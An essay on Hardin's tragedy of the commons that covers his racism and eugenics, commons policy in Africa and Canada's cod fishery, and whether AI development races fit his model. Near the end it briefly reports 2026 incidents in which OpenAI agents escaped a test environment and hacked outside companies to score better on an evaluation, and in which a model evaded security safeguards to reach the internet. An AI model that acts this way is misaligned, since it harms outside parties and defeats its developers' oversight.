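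Hardin's university changed its view of him too. Its 2003 obituary, *Renowned UCSB Bioethicist Garrett Hardin Dead at 88* (Magruder 2003), praised the essay as a fundamental contribution to several fields. Twenty years later, the UCSB Environmental Studies Program, in *Garrett Hardin*, called his ideas "morally repugnant". It said that he had openly supported racial segregation and policies that would help sterilise disabled people and people of colour. His textbook is direct evidence for the claim about sterilising disabled people. The evidence for the claim about sterilising people of colour is less direct, though the California programme he defended sterilised Latino patients at higher rates than others.

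Hardin defended himself in "Living on a Lifeboat", where he assumed that immigrants and natives were "of exactly equal quality" and said that his conclusions depended only on their numbers. A reader can assess that argument without sharing his views on ethnicity. Many of his present critics would also support some of his other causes. Distillations reports that he campaigned for legal abortion from 1963 and helped women, including students, travel to Mexico for the procedure.

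Others defend the essay but not Hardin. The political theorist Peter Levine, in *Garret Hardin and the extreme right*, calls it "appropriately influential" because the problem it describes is so widespread. Scientific American's *Climate Change Is a Fourfold Tragedy*, a reply to Mildenberger, agrees that Mildenberger "rightly draws attention" to Hardin's links with white nationalism, but keeps the word "tragedy" in its title, which Mildenberger wanted to drop.

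When Quiggin criticised Hardin in 2004, several readers objected that the pasture was hypothetical, so facts about English grazing could not refute it. Quiggin replied that confusing common property with open access had done practical harm. He wrote that governments in developing countries had abolished arrangements that worked because they assumed that shared resources must deteriorate, and that in quite a few cases the resources then deteriorated quickly.

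### Forests and cod

Distillations gives the examples of Ghana and Lesotho, which in the 1970s took over forests that communities had long managed together. A 1988 report found that Ghana's forests had become more vulnerable to the tragedy of the commons than they had been when tribal groups held the rights and had some incentive to look after them.

Canada's fisheries service used Hardin's phrase in a 1976 policy report on its Atlantic fisheries, which called for a public body to control who could fish. The report accepted that the offshore fleets were partly responsible for the crowding. But it particularly stressed excess capacity inshore, where Newfoundland's small boats worked, even though about 80% of the cod caught in the late 1960s had come from offshore. Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast in 1977 and later closed its ports to foreign vessels. It then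 bailed out its seafood companies, which boomed in the 1980s while the cod disappeared. In 1992 the government had to close the fishery, putting about 30,000 people out of work.

Hardin's model fits the years when trawlers from many countries competed for the same fish. It fits the final collapse less well, because by then a government was in charge and let its own industry take too much.

### The green ranch in Niger

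Hardin used a fenced ranch in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, as evidence for private ownership. The ranch is probably the dark polygon in a picture taken from the Skylab space station over Niger in the summer of 1973, during a five-year drought. The caption, reproduced by Cosmos Observatory, identifies the polygon as "a range-management ranch".

The ranch rotated its cattle, so four-fifths of its land had none on it at any given time. Ungrazed land would look greener than grazed land in a drought, whoever owned it. A fair comparison would require knowing how many animals each system kept alive per square mile, and where the herds that used to graze inside the fence had gone. Those herds may have added to the crowding outside.

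People quickly drew general lessons from such pictures. Macleod (1974) used satellite images, field surveys and talks with officials to suggest ways to restore the land in Niger, and thought modified versions would work across West Africa.

Ecologists later questioned the theory behind many of these plans. Range managers had assumed that a pasture left alone settles into a natural balance. They knew that both heavy grazing and poor rain could upset that balance, but they could control only the number of animals. According to Seminar's *Misunderstandings of Sahelian land use ecology*, they therefore prescribed smaller herds whatever the cause. In much of the Sahel, rainfall varies so widely that it often affects the grass more than grazing does. Climate scientists have traced the long drought mainly to changes in sea temperatures. Much of the region has grown greener since the 1980s as the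 rains recovered, without a general move to private ranches. The land around some wells and towns is still badly worn.

Where rain is unreliable, fences can also reduce the number of cattle the land supports. Suppose two neighbouring areas can each feed 100 cattle in a wet year and 20 in a dry one, and rain falls on only one of them each year. Herders who can move between them can keep 120 cattle. If a fence divides the areas, each owner can safely keep only the 20 that would survive a dry year, for a total of 40, unless he buys feed or sells animals in time. Dasgupta's example of fenced plots left out losses of this kind.

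### Settling the herders

Governments were trying to settle herders and divide their land long before 1968. In *Conflicts, security and marginalisation* (2016), Haller, van Dijk and colleagues trace such policies to colonial misunderstandings of how herding works, and argue that the policies, as well as overuse by herders, now threaten shared pastures. Kenya passed its law creating group ranches for herders some months before Hardin's essay appeared. Hardin gave officials and development agencies a short, scientific-sounding argument for what many of them already wanted to do.

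Botswana's grazing policy of 1975 used nearly the same argument. The government reasoned that nobody would limit his herd on communal land, because somebody else's cattle would take the space. It leased out large ranches, mostly to people who already had many cattle. People were living on some of the land it had thought empty. The ranchers could also keep using the communal pasture when their own grass ran short, so the policy did little to reduce crowding there.

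The journalist Fred Pearce argues that environmentalists such as Hardin gave herders an undeserved bad name (summarised in The Wilson Quarterly, 2013). He finds little evidence that herders do permanent damage, and thinks ploughing up grassland for crops is the greater danger. Niger has laws to protect its herders' land, but *Beyond Decisions, Laws, and Regulations* (Baba, 2026) reports that the land is still shrinking.

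Shared grazing does not always work either. Researchers who looked for formal grazing rules among African herders found fewer than they had hoped, and some groups apparently manage without them. According to Space War's *The tragedy of the commons - minus the tragedy* (2018), Mark Moritz of Ohio State University and his colleagues found eight cases around the world in which people shared open resources sustainably, under certain conditions.

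A randomised trial in Namibia, *Cooperation in the Commons*, had less encouraging results. A four-year programme to help communities manage their grazing together produced large and lasting improvements in eight of thirteen measures of behaviour and cooperation. But the land, the cattle and household finances did no better, and in some respects did worse. One likely reason is that the communities could not control grazing by herds from outside the programme. Hardin's model would predict this for a pasture that outsiders can still enter.

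### Which conclusions follow from the pasture

The pasture model gives a good reason to limit the use of a scarce resource that is open to everyone. Hardin's other conclusions need further premises.

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the pasture |
|---|---|
| Somebody should limit the use of an open resource that people are overusing | nothing more, if the model's assumptions hold |
| Herders' land should be private | nobody limits its use already, and fences do not make it less productive |
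| Rich countries should not share food through a world bank | aid keeps populations growing, and no conditions on it would work |
| Rich countries should admit almost nobody | they are already nearly full, and newcomers cost them more than they contribute |
| Countries should be ethnically uniform | different ethnic groups cannot live together successfully |
| Governments should influence who has children | intelligence is largely inherited, less able people have more children, and officials can judge ability fairly |

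Hardin was right that a food bank with unlimited withdrawals would weaken the incentive to store grain. The usual answer is to set conditions, such as requiring each country to keep a minimum reserve before it can draw on the bank. Such conditions would make the bank a managed commons, in the sense Hardin accepted in 1988.

His case on immigration has a similar gap. The United States already limited legal immigration in 1974, so it was closer to a pasture with restricted grazing than an open one. Hardin could argue that the limit was too high, but the herdsman's calculation cannot show what it should be. Unlike cows, which only eat the grass, immigrants also work and pay taxes. Excluding them is not mutual coercion either, because they have no vote on it.

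Hardin's pasture example doesn't support his views on ethnic groups, because the herdsmen in it are all alike and the damage doesn't depend on who they are. His eugenics doesn't depend on the example either, since he had published those views eighteen years before the essay. The 1968 essay uses heredity mainly to argue against appeals to conscience, and a reader can reject that argument and still accept the one about the pasture.

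## Whether an AI race has the structure of Hardin's pasture

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build more capable AI first, and each may cut safety work to keep up. Like Hardin's herdsmen, each racer gains from an action whose harm falls partly on other people. But the racers compete for a prize for coming first, and they would not each bear only a small share of a catastrophe, as each herdsman bears only a small share of the lost grass. The contest for the lead is therefore closer to an arms race than to a commons, though some other AI problems are closer to a commons.

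### The arms race in Hardin's first paragraph

Hardin's essay opens with the nuclear arms race. Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, published an article in 1964 about banning nuclear tests. They wrote that both superpowers faced "steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security", and that this dilemma had no technical solution. Hardin quoted them, asked his readers to notice the kind of conclusion they had reached rather than its subject, and argued that the population problem had no technical solution either.

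The pasture would have been a poor model of the arms race, because the superpowers were not using up anything they shared. Each side's missiles made the other less safe, so the other built more. In the earlier numerical example, by contrast, a herdsman whose neighbours add cattle does best to keep fewer himself, because the grass is now worth less to him.

### Race models before 2025

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. It calls the race an arms race and does not mention the commons. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at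 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* times *e* more to it than a rival's win. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more.

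With *μ* = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and 80% for five such teams. If their enmity is half as strong, the risk is zero for two teams and 60% for five. With the stronger enmity, the risk for two teams rises from 50% to 67% if they know their own capabilities, whether or not they also know each other's.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, came closer to Hardin's subject in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper described a "race to the bottom" on safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. A company that cuts safety work to go faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. If they all cut safety work,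 they end up in roughly the same order as before, with more dangerous products. The paper compared this with pollution, which Hardin had treated as the reverse of overgrazing because polluters put something into the commons rather than taking something out.

They listed five things that make cooperation easier: trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains from cheating, and large shared losses if everybody cheats. They also explained that drug companies gain from reaching the market early but do not race to the bottom in the same way, because regulation, liability and customers make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

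Askell and colleagues presented their analysis as a pessimistic case in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledged that companies entering a market late can learn from the leader's mistakes, copy its research and sometimes do better than the leader. They also noted that AI development may have no finishing line, in which case companies would compete to stay ahead indefinitely.

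### The tragedy of the AI commons

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020), the paper that uses Hardin's title most directly, is about why researchers would follow ethics guidelines that nobody enforces, not about a race. An earlier survey had found at least 84 sets of such principles, most published since 2016.

In their model, 100 people divide into groups of up to 20. Everyone starts with the same endowment and decides whether to follow a guideline, which costs a fraction of that endowment. If enough members of a group comply, everyone in it keeps what they have left. If too few do, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have. People then tend to copy others who did better.

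Suppose at least two people in a group of four must comply with a rule, complying uses up 10% of a person's endowment, and if too few comply, everyone loses an expected 50%. Someone who complies alone loses the 10% without preventing the failure. If exactly one other person complies, a second person who complies prevents the failure and keeps 90% instead of an expected 50%. If two others already comply, a third gives up 10% without changing the outcome. Hardin's herdsman always gains by adding a cow, but whether these people gain by breaking the rule depends on what the others do.

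Large groups are less likely to cooperate because each person's choice is less likely to decide the outcome. People cooperate more when it requires little sacrifice and when they think failure would be likely and harmful. LaCroix and Mohseni drew five lessons: keep the sacrifice small, work through small groups, let people choose whether to join, estimate the risks accurately, and avoid bundling many demands into one agreement. They also suggested that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. That advice is doubtful if false alarms make people less willing to believe the next warning.

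The lesson about small groups does not apply well to an AI catastrophe. In the model, each group suffers only from its own failure, so a careful laboratory is safe whatever other laboratories do. If one company's system could harm everybody, the relevant group is everyone exposed to it, and dividing researchers into small teams does not make that group smaller.

LaCroix and Mohseni applied the model to a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, counting a state that ratified it as a cooperator. All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. Their adoption of it is weak evidence about the model, in which anyone who promises to cooperate does so, because governments could adopt the non-binding text without taking on the burden of following it.

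### Uses of the comparison in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers compare AI races to the prisoner's dilemma more often than to Hardin's pasture. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, is one example, published as a report for the research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the same comparison when reporting on a petition that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed by late July. The signatories wanted the United States to support an international framework for slowing AI development, and said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one lab from slowing down alone.

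Company statements are similar. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter on the danger of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In a June 2026 statement reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, Anthropic said that without global coordination, companies and governments would make hard safety decisions under competitive pressure. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. These statements are good evidence of how the companies describe their position, but a company that wants to keep going also benefits from saying it cannot stop alone.

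Policy writers often treat states as the competitors. Chatham House says that competition between the United States and China has stalled discussions of global AI governance.

Two economic models from autumn 2026 describe the shared danger more exactly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which never falls as that firm gets further past it. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs that choose how much computing power to put into research. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three hope to gain.

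The table matches these works to the parts of Hardin's story, though most of them do not make the comparison themselves.

| Work | The pasture | The herdsmen | The damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | nothing that use depletes | competing teams | a disaster caused by the winner |
| Askell and colleagues | a tolerable level of safety | AI companies | riskier products |
| LaCroix and Mohseni | the benefits of following a guideline | researchers or states | a loss for everyone in the group |
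| Amodei | time for safety work to keep up | AI companies and states | loss of control, misuse, economic disruption |
| Fudenberg and Koh | the margin between safety and capability | two firms | the end of both firms' profits |
| Gan | the labs' chance of avoiding catastrophe | three labs | the loss of every lab's stake |

In most of these cases, what corresponds to Hardin's herd is the speed of development or the safety work a developer skips. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) instead treats science as the commons, and the danger it describes is that somebody will enclose it rather than overuse it.

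### The parts of the pasture compared with a race

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that researchers have built formal models of AI races but have done less to compare the structure of these races with that of other coordination failures. Four features of Hardin's pasture are useful for this comparison.

Hardin's pasture is a shared resource that use depletes. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a common-pool resource as one where excluding people is difficult and each person's use leaves less for others. Most of what AI developers use does not meet this definition. Chips and electricity run short, but companies own or buy them. A dataset may be open to many people, but copying it leaves the original intact.

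The closest equivalent to the pasture is the safety margin in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Racing uses up the margin, and safety research restores it during a pause, much as grass grows back when grazing stops. But only the leading firm uses it up. The second firm can advance until it draws level without adding to the danger, whereas every cow on a pasture eats some of the grass. Gan assumes instead that each lab's research adds to the danger, which is closer to grazing. Nobody knows which assumption is more realistic, and the answer probably depends on the type of risk. A single very advanced system might escape its developers' control, while the danger from cyberattacks may grow with the number of companies whose models can carry them out.

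**Who can enter.** Hardin's pasture is open to anyone, but the front of the AI race is much less open because few companies can pay for the data centres that the most advanced models need. Followers can still enter more cheaply by learning from the leaders. Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap. High costs therefore seem to delay newcomers without keeping them out for long.

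Hardin eventually limited his thesis to resources with more than a few users, so a race between two countries or three labs would fall outside it. In the earlier pasture example, two owners lost only about 11% of the profit that a sole owner would have earned. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, even two bitter rivals run a 50% risk of disaster, so having few competitors offers less protection in a race. It does make it easier for them to talk and watch one another.

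More racers usually make matters worse in these models. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Gordon's fishermen stop arriving when there is no profit left, but a firm in an AI race may carry on past that point because it expects to do even worse if a rival achieves AGI first.

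A pasture's grass thins over several seasons, which gives the herdsmen time to respond. An AI catastrophe might give much less warning. For calibration, Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger of an 18-month race falls in its last three months.

AI developers may still get warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on an evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Amodei argued that every leading developer should act as though it had happened to them. Developers can learn from a near miss like this, as herdsmen learn from bare patches of ground, but one may not come before a disaster.

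### A race with a prize of 100

Suppose two developers are competing for a prize worth 100, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them races by cutting safety work, its chance rises to 70%, which adds 20 to its expected winnings. Racing also adds five percentage points to the risk of a disaster that hits the public as well as both developers.

| Developer's own loss in a disaster | Gain from a better chance at the prize | Cost of the extra risk | Result of racing |
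|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +20 | −10 | +10 |
| 400 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| 500 | +20 | −25 | −5 |

A selfish developer races if it would lose 200 in a disaster and holds back if it would lose 500, regardless of what the public would lose. Even if everybody else would lose a million, so that racing adds 50,000 to their expected losses, the developer with 200 at stake still races.

If both race, their chances of winning return to 50% and, if the extra risks add up, disaster is ten percentage points more likely. With 200 at stake, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer is 20 worse off than if both had held back, but neither gains by stopping alone, because its chance of winning would fall to 30%. With 500 at stake, however, each does better to hold back whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues similarly that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on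 superintelligence.

A race differs from the pasture first in its prize. A cow is worth something to its owner even if a neighbour has a larger herd, but much of the reward in a race depends on being ahead. In this example, one developer's extra 20 comes entirely from the other. A larger prize makes racing more tempting. If the prize were worth 300, racing would bring 60, and a developer would race unless its own loss came to at least 1,200. Amodei made a similar point in a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain.

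Not every AI market works like this. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that models of AI competition mostly cover winner-takes-all races, although shared safety tests or agreements to share extraordinary profits could make development more cooperative. The example also leaves out the benefits of getting useful AI sooner, which may be large for the public as well as for the companies.

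The second difference is that a herdsman's share of the damage shrinks as more herdsmen join, whereas a developer destroyed by a disaster would lose everything it has, however many others were destroyed too. But developers ignore everyone else's loss. Each of Gan's three labs, for example, counts only its own stake, a third of what the three would lose together.

A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. Askell and colleagues warn that this may lead companies to give too little weight to the worst disasters. The people who run the company have more to lose, including their lives, so a developer might have 200 at stake as a business while its leaders have far more at stake.

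### Whether a larger catastrophe deters anyone

The example makes a large private loss look like a reliable deterrent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. The paper's reasoning is that if a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, a developer faces that loss whether it leads or follows, so only the prize affects its choice.

In the example, this reduces the five-point increase to zero, so a loss of 500 or 5,000 deters nobody. If racing adds one point of risk, a developer holds back only if it would lose more than 2,000 in a catastrophe. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters less by itself than whether one developer's restraint makes it less likely.

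A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may believe that racing reduces the risk by putting it ahead of them when the danger is greatest. A herdsman cannot sensibly believe that adding a cow protects the pasture. Amodei comes close to the developer's belief when he writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top" on safety. The belief could be right for one lab, but if every lab holds it, they will all race, and most will be wrong about being the safest.

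In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms can respond to each other over time, and both benefit from avoiding disaster. They race if the risk of disaster is low, and restraint is the only equilibrium if it is high. Between these levels, each firm does whatever it expects the other to do.

Their equations also show when the firms face no dilemma. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety. Both firms are then better off racing together as long as this carries an effective risk of disaster below 5% a year. In that case an agreement would not help the firms, and only outsiders lose from the race.

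In this model, faster safety research makes restraint easier. But in the version where risk rises steadily with the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability's maximum rate. Of the model's results, this is the closest to Hardin's first paragraph, which quotes Wiesner and York's similar conclusion that the dilemma of the nuclear arms race has no technical solution.

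Fudenberg and Koh favour openness about capabilities, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose once and cannot respond to what they later learn. Real companies do respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide. English graziers also relied on openness, since neighbours could count the sheep on the moor.

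### Which AI problems are closer to a commons

Gan's model offers a rough way to separate the two structures, because one can remove the contest for the prize and leave the shared danger. With the contest, the labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and run a 4.1% risk. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of this gap. The share depends on whether the contest is removed first or second, and it averages 65% over the two orders. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the average is 44%, so the contest and the shared danger are of similar importance.

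These percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. He assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then makes the contest strong enough to explain that choice, so the contest accounts for whatever the other forces cannot. The exercise still shows that a lab race can contain both a commons problem and an arms race, and that the arms race may well be the larger part.

Openness causes the trouble on Hardin's pasture, where everyone may use the grass, but prevents it in Gan's model. There, labs slow to the pace that is best for them as a group if they all publish their research findings immediately, since none can then get ahead. Findings can be shared this way because, unlike grass, they are not used up. Real publication is slower and less complete than the model assumes, and it would also help foreign rivals.

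Public trust is much closer to a pasture. A company that releases an unreliable product early keeps the revenue, while the resulting scandal makes people warier of every company's products. Anyone with access to a model can also fill the internet with convincing falsehoods. Askell and colleagues give reduced trust in online sources as an example of a harm so diffuse that it would be hard to hold any one company liable. As with a pasture, many people use the resource, the damage builds up gradually, and nobody wins a prize for using up the most. The fit is imperfect because a careful company can earn a better reputation than its rivals. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* also acknowledges that there is little research on how trust and scandals affect races.

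Shared safety margins also fit Hardin's pasture fairly well when several developers add to the same risk and waiting lets defences recover. Safety research is different, because if one lab discovers a better way to test models, others can use the method without leaving less of it. Economists call this a public good, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) considers AI safety in those terms. People usually produce too little of a public good, as Lloyd's partners did. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests starting with safety advances that give little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

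The competition to reach AGI first, between companies or between the United States and China, is closer to Wiesner and York's arms race. The competitors find it harder to agree on a limit because the limit affects who wins. The graziers of Scales Moor could settle on 800 sheep without deciding which of them would come first. Amodei wants coordinated pacing to work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which gives a country that is behind little reason to sign. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of restraint, the trailing firm keeps racing until it catches up, so the leader has to let its lead shrink.

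## What Hardin's errors and politics do to the metaphor in AI debates

People who call an AI race a tragedy of the commons may adopt not only Hardin's picture of shared danger but also his claims that ruin is inevitable, that appeals to conscience are futile, and that coercion and private ownership are the only remedies. Inevitability is the hardest to defend, since Hardin later limited it to commons without rules. His doubts about individual restraint hold up better. His racism does not refute the model, but it is a good reason to check which of his other assumptions people have adopted with it.

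### How far AI development is managed

Hardin's corrected thesis applies only to an unmanaged commons, so whether it fits AI depends on the rules developers already face. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, which is small compared with the $30 billion or more in new funding that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September.

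Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact, on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

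The federal government has also used compulsion. President Trump's June 2026 order on reviewing new models described a voluntary collaboration, and Fortune (2026) quotes him saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

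The test for an unmanaged pasture can be applied here too:

| Question | California and New York laws | White House accord | Between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone keep newcomers out? | no | no | partly, through export controls on chips |
| Is there a limit on how far or how fast each may go? | no | no | no |
| Does anyone check? | developers publish frameworks and report incidents | outside auditors, from the end of 2026 | the US and China have an incident hotline |
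| Is there a penalty? | fines | none | none for racing |

AI development in the United States therefore has some management, like a manor with officers and small fines but no stint limiting how many animals each person may graze. The political scientist David Karpf doubts that officers without real penalties achieve much. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to Amodei's comparison of independent evaluators with bank regulators, because bank regulators are backed by serious government penalties.

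The gap is wider across borders. The European Union's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell there, but no treaty limits how quickly American and Chinese developers may advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the new hotline with China. A hotline can help two governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't require either to slow down. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a public campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow down.

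Even without such an agreement, catastrophe is not inevitable in the way Hardin meant. Suppose a race starts with a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe. If the risk never falls, the chance of catastrophe passes 50% after 14 years and reaches 92% after 50. If safety work halves the risk each year, the total chance stays below about 10%, however long the race lasts. Hardin's conclusion holds only if nobody ever brings the yearly risk down far enough.

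Amodei takes this view. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is much more pessimistic. Lifland thinks very small risks would require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to coordinate. But he too expects the outcome to depend on what governments and companies agree to do.

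### Six companies and the force of shame

Hardin thought that shame could keep order in groups of up to about 150 people. By that figure, the handful of companies leading AI development should be easy to govern. The accord already depends heavily on shame. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

Amodei describes a way for shame to work between competitors. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares this "Race to the Top" to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that Hardin set out to rebut. The mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei gives no figures,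 and the story makes his own company look good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that recruits may name a practice just to show that they will fit in.

OpenAI's record this year is less encouraging. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that the company's executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The people giving and receiving those warnings worked for the same company, so Hardin's theory should have applied to them better than to rival firms. OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Shame may have contributed, but so may fear of lawsuits, new laws or another accident.

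Hardin's figure also counts people, and he took it from Hutterite religious communities, whose members lived and worked together. Six companies employ many thousands of people and answer to investors who may never meet them. A chief executive might feel ashamed in front of five rivals and still do what the investors want. The rivals also cannot see one another's unreleased models the way a Hutterite can see who is missing from the field.

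The small number of companies matters less if one of them is enough to cause a disaster. Hardin wrote in his Econlib entry that "a single nonangel in the commons spoils the environment for all". That exaggerates the danger on a pasture. In the earlier numerical example, nine owners who kept the most profitable total of 40 animals would together earn 1,600. If eight of them stuck to their shares and the ninth kept the number that earned him the most, the herd would grow to about 58 and the joint profit would fall to about 1,284. The loss would be much worse only if the other eight gave up and followed him, which Hardin expected them to do. His remark fits AI better than grazing, because a single reckless developer might cause a catastrophe even if all the others were careful.

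### A six-week delay

Anthropic tried some restraint of its own in the autumn of 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the announcement, in which Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment.

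Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. He also modelled a law Amodei wants, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

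| Measure | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait after each new model | full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait after each new model | superintelligence comes 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later |

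The six-week delay postpones superintelligence by at most one day for every two weeks of waiting, because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is on hold. The 14-day waiting period postpones it by more than two and a half days for each day of waiting, because it applies repeatedly and slows the process by which each model helps to build the next. But Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can still carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

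Hardin argued that conscience is futile because people who hold back lose out to those who don't. He might have taken the figure of two to three days as proof, but Lifland's explanation for the small effect has nothing to do with rivals. A company that stopped all its research would be a much better test. The forecast also measures only how soon danger arrives, so it leaves out the benefit to the public if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model harder to steal.

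For the same reason, the delay is poor evidence of how much a company will sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leader three months ahead would lose half its lead if it fell back the full six weeks, but a company whose research continues probably loses much less. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and was using its computers for the next stage of work on them. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham. Neither had evidence, and outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

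Anthropic has made an argument like Hardin's. In a remark quoted in Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's September essay, the company said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. That is a fair point about a long pause. Mowshowitz objects to the alternative, racing in order to lead others to safer practices, because it also induces them to race.

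Hardin's claim that conscience eliminates itself depended on parents passing it to their children. Companies can lose their scruples faster than a population can if investors abandon the companies that move slowly. Companies can also benefit from scruples if Amodei is right that they help him recruit. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

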